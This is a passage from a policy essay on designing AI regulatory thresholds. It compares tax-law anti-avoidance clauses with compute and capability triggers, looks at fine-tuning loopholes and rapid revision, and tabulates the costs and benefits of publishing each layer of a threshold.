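A lawmaker can keep an exact number and add a clause to catch people who get round it artificially. Tax law has such clauses, so Hendrycks and Khoja overstate how much it differs from other law when they claim that it is one of the only areas without deliberately open-ended standards, and that it is fragile as a result. Since 2010, American tax law has expressly let officials disregard some transactions that have no substantial purpose apart from saving tax. Britain adopted a general rule against abusive tax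 schemes in 2013. Before using it, the tax authority must ask an independent panel for an opinion, and the panel publishes its opinions without naming the taxpayers.

California considered something similar for AI. An early version of the bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, it also covered models that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with that much compute in 2024. A developer could not have escaped this clause by training more efficiently, but it might not have known whether its model was covered until it saw how well the model performed. The legislature removed the clause before passing the bill.

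Pistillo and Villalobos prefer more specific corrections. For a model that learns from an existing one, they suggest that regulators account for a compute saving of up to tenfold, so a developer that used 2 × 10^24 FLOP could be treated as having used 2 × 10^25 and cross the European threshold. For fine-tuning, they proposed that the United States count the extra compute once it exceeded 15% of the original amount, because they found that performance improved significantly at about that level.

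A specific correction to a threshold can create a new loophole. Suppose a developer trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then used another 14% of that amount to fine-tune it. The total would be about 1.03 × 10^26, but the fine-tuning would not count, so the model would stay below the American threshold. California's current law avoids this problem by counting all later fine-tuning.

A broad clause has no such edge, so regulators need some way to tell companies what it covers. Britain's tax panel is a good model for AI. If regulators published anonymous summaries of the cases in which they had applied the clause, companies would gradually learn its scope, and critics could check whether officials were treating similar cases alike. But because there are only a few large developers, readers might easily guess which company a summary described.

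### Lines that change quickly

A government could also publish an exact threshold and change it as soon as companies found a way around it. Several researchers whom Field and colleagues interviewed wanted adaptable rules. One expected any fixed capability threshold to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. Another warned that a red line could prevent useful work if set too early and would be useless if set too late.

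The European Commission can change its compute trigger by delegated act, without a new law, but this still takes time because the European Parliament and the member states normally have three months to object. Officials may also hesitate to use this power, as the Commission's long hesitation over the 10^25 FLOP trigger has shown.

Rapid changes to a threshold also make planning difficult. Designing a chip or preparing a large training run takes many months, so a company that expects the threshold to move may stay well below it. The rule-maker then gets some of the over-compliance that vagueness produces, but the public can still see what the rule was on any given day.

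Quick revision is riskier when a company controls its own threshold, because it can loosen the threshold just as its model approaches it. A simple safeguard would be to apply stricter wording immediately, but looser wording only to models whose training started after the change. The company could still correct a mistake in its framework, but could not weaken its commitment for a model that was almost ready to sell.

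### Publishing each layer

These arrangements work because a rule-maker can publish some parts of a threshold and keep others confidential. The benefits and drawbacks also depend on whether the threshold concerns chips, compute or capabilities.

| Layer | Chip performance caps | Compute triggers | Capability thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line | Gain: exporters can comply. Cost: designers can build chips to the limit. | Gain: developers know their duties before training. Cost: some may trim a run or move compute elsewhere. | Gain: the public can hold a company to its promise. Cost: attackers get a broad idea of where safeguards begin. |
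| Reason | Gain: critics can ask whether the cap measures the right thing. Cost: rivals learn which uses worry the government. | Gain: readers can tell a rough filter from an estimate of danger. Cost: usually small. | Gain: experts can challenge the company's view of the threat. Cost: too much detail could suggest a route to harm. |
| Test | Gain: everybody gets the same answer for the same chip. Cost: designers see which features do not count. | Gain: developers count compute consistently. Cost: they see which techniques do not count. | Gain: others can repeat the test. Cost: dangerous content may spread, and models may train on the answers. |
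| Result | Gain: exporters can check for equal treatment. Cost: competitors learn about customers and volumes. | Gain: the public knows which models the law covers. Cost: rivals can better estimate a model's size, price or release date. | Gain: outsiders can see whether a company crossed its own line. Cost: rivals learn what is possible. |
| Safeguard | Gain: legislators can judge whether licence conditions are adequate. Cost: smugglers learn where the checks are. | Gain: the public can see what the duties achieve. Cost: small, unless the details expose weak security. | Gain: researchers can look for flaws. Cost: thieves and malicious users can plan around specific defences. |
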